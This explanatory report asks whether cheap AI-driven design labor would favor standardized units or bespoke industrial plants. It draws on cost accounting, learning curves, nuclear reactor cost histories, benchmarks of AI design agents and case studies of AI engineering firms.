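# Cheap AI design labor and the choice between standardized units and bespoke plants

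## What are standardized units and bespoke plants, and where does design labor come in?

Industry can add productive capacity with standardized units or bespoke plants. A *standardized unit*, such as a solar panel, is a product or plant of any size that its makers build many times from one fixed design. A *bespoke plant*, such as a dam, is one that engineers design for a single site and customer and that a contractor builds once. Both need *design labor*, the work of specifying, calculating, drawing, checking and documenting a thing before anyone builds it, but each bespoke plant needs a new round of it.

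If AI makes design work cheap and fast, either standardized units or bespoke plants could gain more. Makers of small standardized units could improve their designs more often and put each improvement into the next batch. But cheap design could also favor bespoke plants, because buyers accept a standard design that fits the site imperfectly partly to avoid paying for a new one. Nobody seems to have directly tested which route would gain more, so arguments about it have to rely on cost accounting and the record of earlier technologies.

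The choice between standardized units and bespoke plants affects forecasts of an "industrial explosion", in which AI systems direct factories and robots that build more factories and robots. Such growth can go no faster than each round of plants can produce the next. If copying small units remains faster, the speed of growth will depend in large part on production lines, whereas a shift to large bespoke plants would add construction times of several years.

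### Size and repetition

Standardized units and bespoke plants both come in small and large sizes, but debates about the two routes often set "small and modular" against "large and custom", as if size and repetition always went together.

| | Copied from one design | One-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Solar panels | A custom machine for one factory |
| **Large** | A series of identical reactors | A dam |

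The usual terms for unit size come from energy research. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) calls a technology *granular* when its units are small, cheap in absolute terms and easy to divide, so that capacity tends to grow by replication. *Lumpy* technologies have large, costly, indivisible units and tend to grow by making each unit bigger. The terms mark the ends of a continuum. In The Conversation, the researchers contrasted a million 1-kilowatt solar panels with a single 1-gigawatt reactor, which has the same rated capacity. Small units are not necessarily standardized, and Wilson and colleagues list standardization as a condition that granular technologies must meet before they can spread on a mass scale.

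Some nuclear plants are large but built repeatedly to the same design. South Korea's costs fell as it repeated its own OPR-1000 reactor, according to *Right-Sizing Reactors* (Lovering, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an American think tank. In France, costs rose very little within each series of reactors but went up when a new, larger series began. American utilities ordered many designs from many vendors and engineering firms, and raised reactor sizes quickly. The comparison suggests that repeating a design helps control costs, but Korea and France also had centralized, state-supported nuclear industries, which may account for some of the difference.

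Repetition also comes in degrees. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) sorts low-carbon technologies by design complexity and by how much they need customizing. Malhotra and Schmidt gave Roberts examples of the customization scale in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?* A solar module looks much the same in India, Switzerland and the United States. A rooftop solar system uses standard modules, but installers adapt the mounting to the roof. A retrofit of a building's outer shell depends on the existing building, the climate and the owner's taste, so even a small retrofit is largely a one-off. Technologies also move along the scale. Early wind turbines came in many local designs, and manufacturers later converged on platforms with a standard core and adaptations such as special blade coatings for cold or desert sites.

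A single project can combine standardized and bespoke work. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and onshore wind projects into the main equipment and everything else, including installation and permits, which the industry calls "balance of system". For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the rest of a wind project has not become cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that wind installation has been hard to standardize. They also point out that turbines kept growing and that bigger ones are harder to install, so the wind figures combine the effects of repetition and turbine size.

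### From concept to operation

Design labor is easiest to place by following one bespoke plant, say a chemical works, from first idea to first product.

| Stage | What happens | Design labor? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The owner picks a plant type, capacity and location; engineers sketch a block diagram | Yes |
| Front-end design | Engineers draw process flows, then piping and instruments, and lay out the site | Yes |
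| Detailed engineering | Engineers complete specifications, datasheets, final layouts and electrical diagrams | Yes |
| Checking | Other engineers review the calculations and drawings | Yes |
| Approval | Regulators examine the design and the site | Partly: the applicant's documents and answers |
| Procurement | Buyers take bids and place orders; suppliers make the equipment | Partly: technical review of bids |
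| Construction | Crews lay foundations and install steel, pipes and wiring | No, apart from changes to the drawings |
| Start-up and operation | Operators test the plant and run it | No |

The stages overlap in practice, and owners commit a good deal of money before the design is complete. *Cost Estimate Classification System* (Christensen and Dysert, 2011), a guideline for AACE International, an association of cost engineers, describes the norms for oil, gas and chemical processing. At the concept stage, an estimate can take less than an hour. The low end of the range for the final cost is then 20% to 50% below the estimate, and the high end is 30% to 100% above it. Owners typically authorize the budget when engineering is 10% to 40% complete and the high end is 10% to 30% above the estimate. When engineering is 65% to 100% complete, the high end is 3% to 15% above the estimate.

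So design labor produces both instructions for the builders and knowledge of what the plant will cost. An owner with cheap engineering could carry the design much further before committing any money. The cost estimate would become more precise only up to a point, because unfamiliar technology and complexity widen its range at every stage. Experience can also improve an estimate without more drawings. Christensen and Dysert note that a first rough estimate for a repeat project with good cost records may be as accurate as a budget-stage estimate for a plant that uses new technology.

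Approval is a separate item because some of it applies to the design and some to the site. Lovering reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission several years ago estimated average fees of $54 million to certify a reactor design, $32 million for a combined license to build and operate, and $12 million for an early site permit. A certified design can be used for many plants, but new projects incur the other two fees even when the reactor is an exact copy.

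### Costs that a design incurs once

Accountants describe the difference between the two routes by separating nonrecurring from recurring costs. A maker pays *nonrecurring costs* once per design, however many copies follow. *Recurring, Nonrecurring, Fixed, and Variable Costs*, from the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, lists these as design and analysis, the tests that qualify a product for use, and tooling. Recurring costs return with each unit and include manufacturing, testing the finished units, and engineering support for production.

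Suppose a plant costs $50 million to design and $200 million to equip and build. If the owner builds it once, as a bespoke plant, design makes up a fifth of the $250 million total. If the same design is used for 100 plants, each plant's share of the design cost is $500,000, or about a quarter of one percent of its $200.5 million total.

If AI halves the cost of the design, the $25 million saving lowers the cost of the bespoke plant by the full amount, but the cost of each copy by only $250,000. This difference is central to the argument that cheap design favors bespoke plants.

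Tooling and qualification tests are nonrecurring costs, but they are mostly physical work, so cheaper drawings and calculations do not remove them. Copies of a standard design still need some design labor, because someone has to fit the foundations to the ground and connect the plant to local power and water.

### Wright's law

Spreading the design cost is one reason that copies are cheap. The other is *learning by doing*, the fall in cost that comes from making the same thing repeatedly. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the effect in 1936. As Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, recounts, Wright put the cost of airplanes on one axis and their number in the production sequence on the other, and on logarithmic scales the points fell along a straight line. In symbols,

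c(n) = a × n^(−b)

where c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The *experience rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). Cost analysts still work this way: the *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies the same curve to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

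At an experience rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51.20 and the hundredth about $23. Costs fall fastest over the early units because each further 20% cut takes twice as many additional units as the last.

Analysts read the formula in two ways. Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?* that Wright's version gives the average cost of all units so far, while J. R. Crawford's 1947 version gives the cost of each unit, as in the example above. The choice matters when few units are built. In Wright's version, a 20% rate lowers the average cost of the first two units to $80, so the second costs only $60.

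Production of Boeing's B-17 bomber shows how much learning can reduce labor. The five airframes that Boeing's Seattle plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Mishina fits the standard curve to these data and gets an experience rate of 27.9%. The price the government paid fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up most of it and partly because the later bombers were better. An experience rate for labor hours is thus a poor guide to the rate for total cost.

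Mishina also warns against attributing the whole decline to learning. Monthly output at the plant rose from 5 aircraft to a peak of 362, and a higher production rate brings savings apart from learning. When cumulative output and the production rate rise together, their effects are hard to separate statistically. Ahern and colleagues compared learning curves with and without the production rate on 68 US Air Force aircraft programs, and found that including it cut the typical prediction error by about a tenth.

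The law applies only to recurring cost, as GAO stresses, because learning needs repetition. A bespoke plant therefore benefits little from it directly, although crews and engineers carry skills from one job to the next. Wright attributed the falling cost partly to workers facing fewer changes in what they were making. A manufacturer who uses cheap AI design to revise a product every month gives up some of that steadiness in exchange for a better product.

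Unit size matters because smaller units mean more repetitions for the same total capacity. Lovering cites a US Department of Energy comparison in which a utility building 7 gigawatts reaches its 7th reactor if each is 1 gigawatt, and its 23rd if each is 300 megawatts. At a 20% experience rate, the 7th large reactor costs 53% as much as the first large one, and the 23rd small reactor costs 36% as much as the first small one.

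However, the small reactor starts at a higher cost per kilowatt. Engineers often estimate this penalty by raising the ratio of the two sizes to a power. With the average exponent that Lovering reports, the first 300-megawatt unit costs about 62% more per kilowatt than the first large one. If the first large reactor costs 100 per kilowatt, the 7th large unit costs 53 and the 23rd small unit costs 59, so learning has closed most of the gap. If both sizes learn equally fast, the small unit is cheaper only when the experience rate exceeds about 24%.

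That threshold depends on an average scaling value taken from American reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Lovering notes that the scaling rule holds only between larger and smaller versions of much the same design. Still, a near tie is consistent with *Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues, 2013), which found that, for basic infrastructure such as power generation and transport, the learning from mass-producing small units generally matches the capital savings from building bigger ones.

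## How much of a plant's cost is design, and how much can AI remove?

How much AI can lower a plant's cost by doing the engineering depends on engineering's current share of that cost and on how much of the work AI can take over. Even a modest fall in design cost could change the choice between one large unit and a run of small ones when the two cost nearly the same.

### Design's share of cost and schedule

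Alex Modon told Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, that engineering makes up 3% to 15% of a large industrial project's cost. Modon heads Unlimited Industries, a California company that uses AI to design and build such projects. Most of the rest goes to equipment, materials and construction. He did not break down his estimate by type of plant. In the earlier example of a $250 million plant, design makes up a fifth of the cost, which is above his range.

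Design's share of a plant's cost probably depends on how much of the plant the owner can buy ready-made. The makers of solar panels and gas turbines have already designed the main equipment of a solar farm or a gas plant, so the project's own engineers mostly work on layout, foundations and connections. Refineries are at the other extreme. Modon said that engineers treat each new refinery as unique, although the industry has built many, and that even a small change to an earlier design creates a lot of new work.

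The price of a panel or turbine also includes some of its maker's design costs. These count as equipment costs in a project's accounts, so the engineering budget understates the design labor in a plant. But cheaper design would lower the price of each panel or turbine only slightly, as with other standardized units.

Nuclear plants have more detailed cost accounts. In the 1970s and 1980s the engineering firm United Engineers & Constructors compiled the Energy Economic Data Base, a set of power plant cost models, for the US government. One model describes a well-run project to build a 1,144-megawatt reactor that entered service in 1987. The project cost $1,456 million in 1987 dollars, before financing. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) assigns $614 million of this to construction subcontractors, $518 million to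 equipment suppliers and $325 million to a design and management team. The team's share is 22% of the total, but it also pays for field supervision, quality control, testing and start-up, so the project's own design work must have cost less than that.

The database also includes a model of the same type of plant based on the median American experience of the time, at a cost of $2,529 million. The accounts that cover the design and management team are $606 million higher in this version, which brings them to about 37% of the total. The share therefore depends on both how much there is to design and how well the project goes.

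Design also takes time. Modon put it at six to nine months of a data center's critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project can finish. He said engineering is typically about 30% complete when the owner commits to build, which is within the 10% to 40% range that Christensen and Dysert give for process plants. The remaining engineering overlaps with later stages, so removing it would shorten the project by less than the time engineers spend on it.

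Forsyth and colleagues cite advice from the US Department of Energy and the International Atomic Energy Agency that planning before construction should take up to half of a nuclear plant's schedule. This planning includes more than design. Construction took 72 months in the well-run model and 98 months in the median one.

| Project | Share or duration | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial projects | 3% to 15% of cost | Engineering |
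| Well-run US reactor, 1987 | 22% of cost | Engineering, management, field supervision, testing and start-up |
| Median US reactor, 1987 | About 37% of cost | The same |
| Data center | 6 to 9 months | Design on the critical path |
| Nuclear plant, as advised | Up to half of the schedule | All planning before construction |

### Why American reactors became more expensive

American reactors show that the costs around a design can grow even when the reactor stays the same. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) compares the costs of 107 American plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding financing. Cost per watt rose by 115% with each doubling of the total capacity built, which is an experience rate of −115% in Wright's law.

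An average over all plants could hide designs that did become cheaper, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 gigawatts each installed by American utilities. Costs rose for all four, whereas an international guideline for estimating reactor costs assumes that cost falls by 6% with each doubling of capacity beyond 8 gigawatts. The first plant built was the cheapest for three of the designs and among the cheapest for the fourth.

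To find the sources of the increase, Eash-Gates and colleagues took the database's figures for one type, a Westinghouse reactor with four coolant loops, and split the cost into 61 accounts. They calculated each account's contribution to the rise between 1976 and 1987 as

contribution = (c₂ − c₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

where c is the cost of the account, C is the cost of the whole plant, and the subscripts stand for the two years. The accounts for *indirect costs*, meaning costs other than the equipment, materials and hands-on labor that go into the plant itself, contributed 72% of the rise.

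Home-office engineering, which includes purchasing, cost control and scheduling as well as design, was one of the indirect costs that grew most. The others were on-site supervision, temporary buildings for construction, and payroll insurance and taxes.

The 72% is indirect costs' share of the increase in a reactor's cost, not design's share of the total, and design is only one part of indirect costs. Suppose a plant cost $100 in the first year, including $25 of indirect costs, and $200 in the second. If indirect costs made up $72 of the extra $100, they would now come to $97, or just under half of the total. Design would be some fraction of that $97, which would also cover supervisors' salaries and site offices.

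Comparing the two models for 1987 gives a similar figure. The median plant cost $1,073 million more than the well-run one, and indirect costs made up $791 million, or 74%, of the difference. Changes in regulation over time cannot explain this gap, since both models describe the same year. Indirect costs seem to grow whenever a project goes badly, whatever the original cause.

In 1988, the database's compilers suggested several reasons why indirect costs rose so much while the reactor model stayed the same. They thought that safety rules had multiplied and designers had kept changing their plans to meet them. Engineers had also worked too little ahead of the construction crews, and parts had clashed on site, so crews had to redo work. Quality assurance had been inflexible and morale low. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that the literature offers many such explanations but little quantitative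 evidence for them.

The same pressures help explain why later copies cost more than the first. Plants with the same reactor model still differed in their sites and in the rest of their design. Later copies also had to meet newer rules, especially after Three Mile Island. Because the number of copies grew as the years passed, the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effect of other changes over time. A 2015 study by Berthélemy and Rangel, which Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, did find that standardization lowered costs in the United States and France. The American record is therefore weak evidence against copying itself, and better evidence that repeating the reactor model achieves little when the rest of the plant and the rules keep changing.

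Crews also became less productive. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied this in the construction of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its dimensions stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but workers installed about 40% less steel and about 50% less concrete per hour. In interviews from the period, craft workers at nuclear sites said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. They lacked materials and tools, worked in overcrowded areas, and waited for crews from other trades.

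A new design was the main cause of rising containment costs after 1987. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, so its designers separated the steel shell from the surrounding concrete. Each layer then had to withstand loads alone. The steel became five times as thick, which accounted for 70% of the increase in the building's direct cost between 1987 and 2017. The containment building was only 3% to 4% of total plant cost in the earlier period, so these figures may not hold for the whole plant, but they show how a design decision can add costs that are recorded as steel and labor.

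### Who causes overruns and who receives the money

Forsyth and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the extra cost of a badly run project comes from its designers and managers. They modeled the cost difference between the two 1987 plants, which is $1.31 billion including the added interest on a larger and later project. In their model, rework causes 48% of the overrun, low productivity on site 30%, additional financing 18% and the direct effect of supply delays 4%.

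They then separated the parties that cause overruns from those that receive the resulting payments. In one example, an equipment supplier finds an error in a drawing and returns it to the reactor vendor. The owner pays the vendor's engineers to correct the drawing, the supplier for idle factory time, and the construction crews for waiting, and pays the lenders extra months of interest. One design error causes all of these costs, but only the payment to the vendor's engineers is counted as engineering.

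| Party | Share of overrun caused | Share received as payment |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 41% | 38% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% |
| Nuclear regulator | 22% | 0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% |

The design and management team causes $532 million of overruns, more than the $325 million it is paid for its work on the well-run plant. If that is roughly right, owners have more to gain from better engineering and management than from paying less per hour for them.

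The shares depend heavily on assumptions, though, and Forsyth and colleagues call the model a stylized exercise. They set the engineering firm's skill at the middle of their scale and used a 1980 survey of construction workers to assign blame for lost working hours. The survey answers are consistent with the design and management team causing anywhere from 19% to 82% of the losses. The model uses the midpoint of each party's range, scaled so that the shares add up to 100%.

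The regulator's share represents rework that followed from starting construction with an incomplete design. The model assigns all of this rework to the regulator because American authorities often ordered changes in the 1970s and 1980s. On a project today, some of it would belong to the designers. On the other hand, the design and management team includes the firm that runs the site, so part of its 41% has nothing to do with drawings or calculations.

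### What AI has cut so far

The largest reported savings in plant engineering come from Unlimited Industries. The company said in a statement published by Robotics and Automation News that it had cut pre-construction engineering on one industrial project from six months to a few weeks. If "a few weeks" means four, that is a reduction of about 85%. The company did not name the project or say how many hours its engineers worked, so the cost may not have fallen as much as the calendar time.

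Modon's account of the method makes a large saving in time plausible. Engineers usually work in separate programs for drawing, calculation, simulation and document review, and copy the same data between them. Unlimited put these tools on a single platform with one set of data, which AI agents can also use. For example, an engineer can ask an agent to compare a conveyor belt with a pneumatic system for moving material, which might take a person a week. The agent reads suppliers' specifications, runs simulations and reports the result. But when Modon gave the interview, Unlimited had not finished building a plant, so its designs had not yet been tested in construction or operation. He hoped to have the first plant running by the end of the following year.

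Westinghouse has applied AI to construction planning. *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (Nuclear News, 2025) describes a tool, demonstrated by Westinghouse and Google, that reads the three-dimensional model of an AP1000 and breaks construction into tasks, a job that takes people months. The tool then simulates disruptions, such as late deliveries or a shortage of electricians, and reorders the tasks around them. In the demonstration, it lowered the estimated cost of 345 tasks in one room from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million, a 26% reduction.

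Both figures are estimates for a simulated job, so a real crew may not save as much. But construction makes up about 60% of the cost of an AP1000. If crews achieved the same saving on all of it, the plant would cost about 16% less, which is more than Modon's top figure for all engineering.

Other nuclear companies want AI to reduce paperwork. Aalo Atomics, which plans a 10-megawatt reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, has used Microsoft's AI tools to prepare permit documents. Aalo and Microsoft reported faster permitting, but the announcement included no figures for the time or money saved. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a larger partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that aims to cut licensing paperwork at the national laboratories and automate the control of reactors.

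AI agents have been tested on smaller jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers. Human evaluators counted a project as automated if the AI's version was at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The failures included floor plans that did not match the client's sketches and houses whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next.

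The top score rose more than sixteenfold over the next 13 months. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for a model it released in November 2026, lists a score of 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Any judgment about what AI cannot design may therefore soon be out of date.

These projects are much smaller than the engineering of a plant. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. All 240 were worth about $144,000 in total, while engineering for a $100 million plant would cost $3 million even at Modon's low figure. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required teamwork or discussion with the client, and designing a plant requires both. The score is also an average over many fields, including some far from engineering, such as audio production. It is good evidence that AI can complete a growing share of self-contained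 design tasks, but weaker evidence about whether it can coordinate thousands of documents for one plant.

### Drafting, checking and responsibility

Faster drafting reduces only the part of the design cost that comes from drafting. Engineers also check each other's calculations, prove to regulators that the design meets the rules, and take responsibility for the result. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to seal the drawings for buildings and public works and can be held liable for them.

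In nuclear construction, much of the growth in indirect cost came from work of this kind. Forsyth and colleagues quote the database's compilers, who traced most of the period's cost increase to activities for "meeting accountability type requirements", including design reviews, verification of analyses, written procedures, inspection and testing. AI could do some of the paperwork and perhaps a good deal of the verification. Inspection and physical tests would still be needed, and someone would still have to answer for the design.

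So far, the companies have kept people in that role. At Westinghouse a person reviews and approves each schedule change, and at Unlimited the agent's work goes back to the engineer who assigned it. If reviewers must understand a design before approving it, their time could limit the number of designs once drafting is nearly free. Suppose drafting takes 70% of the engineering hours and checking takes 30%. Free drafting would cut the cost of a design by 70%, but the same reviewers could still check only as many designs as before.

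How hard a design is to check depends partly on what reviewers can compare it with. In the freelance benchmark, evaluators needed an average of 11 minutes per project, because they had a finished human version next to the AI's and only had to decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. Reviewers of a standardized unit can similarly compare it with earlier copies that are already running and concentrate on what has changed. A bespoke plant has no earlier copy, so reviewers must check more of the design from first principles. If AI makes drafting cheap, the cost of a bespoke plant could therefore fall by less than the drop in drafting hours suggests.

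AI may also make some of this checking cheaper. Mazeika and colleagues found that AI agents in 2025 often failed to notice and correct their own mistakes, particularly in visual work such as architecture. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 checks its own work over several days. If such checks prove reliable on engineering projects, a licensed engineer might need to examine only the most consequential parts.

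Unlimited has taken on more financial liability than contractors usually do. Contractors often charge for changes that arise after the owner has signed. Modon said Unlimited's contracts do not allow such charges, so the company bears the loss if a project costs more than the agreed price. He argued that Unlimited can offer these terms because cheap engineering lets it complete the design before it sets a price. The terms give Unlimited a strong reason to find errors early, but their value to owners also depends on whether a young company could pay for a large overrun.

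### The ceiling on direct savings

The most that cheap design can save directly follows from its share of the cost. If design accounts for a share s of a project's cost, and AI removes a fraction f of the design cost, the owner saves

direct saving = s × f

The saving cannot exceed s, design's share of the plant's cost, because AI can at most remove all of the design cost (f = 1). If design is 10% of the cost, free design saves 10%, and a fixed budget buys about 11% more plants.

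| Design's share of cost | Saving if design costs half as much | Saving if design is free | Additional plants from the same budget if design is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 15% | 18% |
| 22% | 11% | 22% | 28% |

The last row includes all design and management costs for the well-run reactor, so it overstates what free design alone could save. Free design would save less on copies of an existing design than in any of these rows.

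A similar limit applies to time. A project with six months of design followed by 24 months of construction takes 30 months. Cutting design to one month would shorten the project by a sixth, to 25 months, and even instant design would only shorten it to 24.

Savings beyond these limits have to come from better designs or fewer errors, which reduce the cost of equipment, materials and construction. Unlimited's statement includes a possible example from a second project, where its AI compared tens of thousands of configurations and found one that lowered the projected capital cost by more than 50%. Even at the top of Modon's range, free engineering would account for only 15 percentage points of that, so most of the reduction must have come from a plant that was cheaper to equip and build. The company did not describe the design it used for comparison, and a poor one would make the improvement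 look larger.

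## What does standardization save besides design work?

Copying a plant saves design work, but copies also cost less to make, approve, finance and run. Cheap design affects only some of these other savings, so standardized units would keep some of their advantage even if design were free.

### Savings in the factory and on site

A maker of standardized units can buy molds and special machines that would never pay for themselves on a single plant. A $10 million mold adds $10,000 to the cost of each part if the factory makes 1,000 of them, and the full $10 million if it makes only one.

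Standardization lets workers get faster through repetition, as they did on Boeing's B-17 bombers. Clearer drawings would help a crew building something for the first time, but the crew would still lack practice. Robots that share what each one learns could shrink this advantage, though that would be an improvement in construction labor rather than design.

Repeat orders can also lower suppliers' costs. In their 2013 working paper *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel expect economies of scale in steam generators and turbines when a country builds several similar reactors at once. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that higher output per factory explains over a third of the fall in solar module costs from 2001 to 2012. An owner who orders one custom turbine gets no such saving, even if AI designs it quickly.

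### Savings in approval, operation and finance

One design approval can serve many plants. At the fees Lovering reports, the owner of a single reactor with a new design would pay the American regulator $98 million for the design, the license and the site. If ten plants shared the design, the fees would be about $49 million per plant. AI can cut the applicant's paperwork, but the regulator still has to review each new design.

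An approval is worth less if the rules change or the next plant is in another country. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a count showing that American nuclear safety guidelines rose from 3 in 1970 to 143 by 1978, which made it hard for vendors to keep a design fixed. Each country's regulator also certifies designs separately, with its own requirements and timetable. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that regulators in several countries should certify a design jointly, which would increase the savings from copying it.

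Operators of a running plant find faults that its designers missed. If a pump seal wears out early at the first plant, the operators of later copies can replace their seals before they fail. AI simulations could find some of these faults before construction, which would help the owners of bespoke plants most. Copies also share any fault that nobody has found yet. In 2021 the French utility EDF discovered cracks in pipes at its Civaux nuclear plant and took all four reactors of that model offline.

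Identical plants can share spare parts. Suppose a transformer has a 2% chance of failing in any year and a replacement takes a year to arrive. The owner of a bespoke plant needs a spare on site to avoid a long shutdown. Twenty identical plants could share two spares, and the chance of more than two failures in a year would be under 1%. Operators can also move between identical plants with little retraining. AI could narrow the training gap by writing manuals and building a simulator for each bespoke plant, but each would still need its own spare parts.

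Lenders care about how far a project's final cost might exceed its budget. Wilson and colleagues found that in 350 electricity projects, the risk of overruns tended to rise with the size of hydro, nuclear and other thermal plants, but to fall with the size of solar and wind projects. They attribute the difference to modular construction, since a larger solar farm contains more of the same panels. Lower risk can reduce the interest rate on a project's debt. On a $1 billion loan repaid over 30 years, the annual payment is about $65 million at 5% interest and $89 million at 8%.

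A finished design would reassure lenders to a bespoke plant, but lenders to a standardized plant can also check what earlier copies cost.

The table lists how cheap design would change copies' advantage over a bespoke plant. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries are inferences from how each saving works.

| Saving from copies | Effect of cheap design on the advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
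| Tooling | Untouched | Someone still has to make and test the tools |
| Workers' learning | Untouched | Crews learn by building |
| Supplier volume | Untouched | Suppliers' costs depend on how many units they make |
| One approval | Reduced | AI prepares documents, but regulators review each design |
| Known failure modes | Reduced | Simulation finds some faults before operation |
| Shared spares | Untouched | Custom parts fit only one plant |
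| Shared training | Reduced | AI can prepare training for each plant |
| Predictable cost | Reduced | Owners can finish the design before borrowing |

### Unit size and learning across technologies

Standardized units are often small as well, so it is hard to tell how much of these savings comes from standardization. Some of the broadest evidence on unit size comes from Wilson and colleagues, who collected data on energy technologies as different as cars and nuclear plants. They treated each technology as one data point and compared its unit size or unit cost with how fast it became cheaper and how fast it spread.

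The study measured learning in two ways. The conventional experience rate is measured per doubling of total capacity, so it mixes the effect of repetition with the savings from building bigger units. The "de-scaled" rate is measured per doubling of the number of units and removes the savings from unit size. By both measures, technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in those rates.

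Wilson and colleagues measured speed of deployment as the number of years a technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market. Technologies with cheaper units tended to spread faster, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation. Cars were an exception. They are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they required new roads and changes in how people lived.

These correlations cannot separate the effect of standardization from that of size. Small technologies are also simpler, with unit cost accounting for 77% of the variation in the number of component parts. They are easier to make in factories, too, and factory production is better suited to standard designs. A solar panel may have become cheap because it is small, simple or standardized, or because of all three. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons leave out other influences, such as the effect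 of profitability on how fast a technology spreads. To isolate the effect of standardization, researchers would need data on many large plants built to a shared design and many small units built to one-off designs.

A separate review, *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020), has the same limitation. It compared published learning rates for 41 technologies. The rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size, and size accounted for 22% of the variation. But technologies that use energy, such as appliances and vehicles, had the smallest units and the highest average learning rate, at 20%, compared with 10% for technologies that supply energy. The two technologies with the lowest rates, hydroelectric dams and pumped storage, had the largest units, but builders must also fit each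 one to its terrain.

Savings from larger units can also be mistaken for learning. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of units built from the effects of unit and project size. They attributed a substantial part of the fall in cost in several technologies to larger sizes. For offshore wind, cost rose with the number of turbines installed and fell as turbines grew. Project costs also depend on conditions such as water depth and distance from shore, so this does not mean that repetition made turbines more expensive.

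### Repeating a reactor design

A study of a single technology can hold more of these differences constant. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used the construction costs of American and French reactors between 1966 and 2002, before interest. They had 128 observations, with each pair of French reactors counted as one. In simplified form, their cost equation is

ln(cost per megawatt) = a × ln(build time) + b × ln(experience) + c × ln(size) + other factors

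The other factors include wages, cement prices and the effects of major nuclear accidents. The equation uses logarithms, so a, b and c are the percentage changes in cost when build time, experience or size, respectively, rises by 1%. A second equation estimates build time.

Cost and build time affect each other, since a utility can pay extra to finish sooner. To estimate how build time affects cost, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel used forecasts of electricity demand. High expected demand gives a utility a reason to build faster but should not directly change the cost of construction. That assumption could fail if high expected demand also made engineers and equipment scarce.

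They divided experience into four types, depending on whether it came from the same reactor model and whether it came from the same *architect-engineer*, the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the contractors. Cost fell significantly only when the same firm had already built the same model. After allowing for changes in build time, each 1% increase in this experience lowered cost by 0.124%.

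Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel interpret the exponent of 0.124 as a 12.4% saving on the second reactor. Under Wright's law, however, that exponent means cost falls by about 8% with each doubling of the number built. This is well below the 24% at which small reactors would become cheaper than large ones in the earlier comparison.

Reactor size had a much stronger effect than repetition. Doubling a reactor's size lowers its cost per megawatt by an estimated 31%, even after allowing for the longer construction time. A firm would need to build about 19 reactors of the same model for repetition to save as much.

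Repeating a model did not measurably shorten construction. But reactors took less time to build when a country had fewer different models under construction. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured this with a concentration index,

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where each s is one model's share of the reactors under construction. If all the reactors are the same model, H is 1. If they are evenly divided among five models, it is 0.2. The average was 0.15 for American reactors and 0.47 for French ones. In the main model, moving from the American average to the French one would shorten construction by about 17%. A larger dataset, covering build times in six countries, implies a reduction of 9% to 14%.

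Country averages do not follow this pattern. British reactors had the highest average index, 0.86, but took 8.6 years to build, while Japanese reactors averaged 0.34 and took 4.1 years. The statistical model controls for lasting differences between countries, so its estimates depend mainly on changes within each country over time.

Shorter construction also lowers cost. In the main model, each 1% reduction in build time lowers cost by 1.9%. In a version that also includes nuclear patents, the reduction in cost is 1.1%, and each 1% increase in the country's stock of patents raises cost by 1.4%. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel attribute the increase to nuclear innovation's focus on safety, which makes reactors safer but more complex and expensive.

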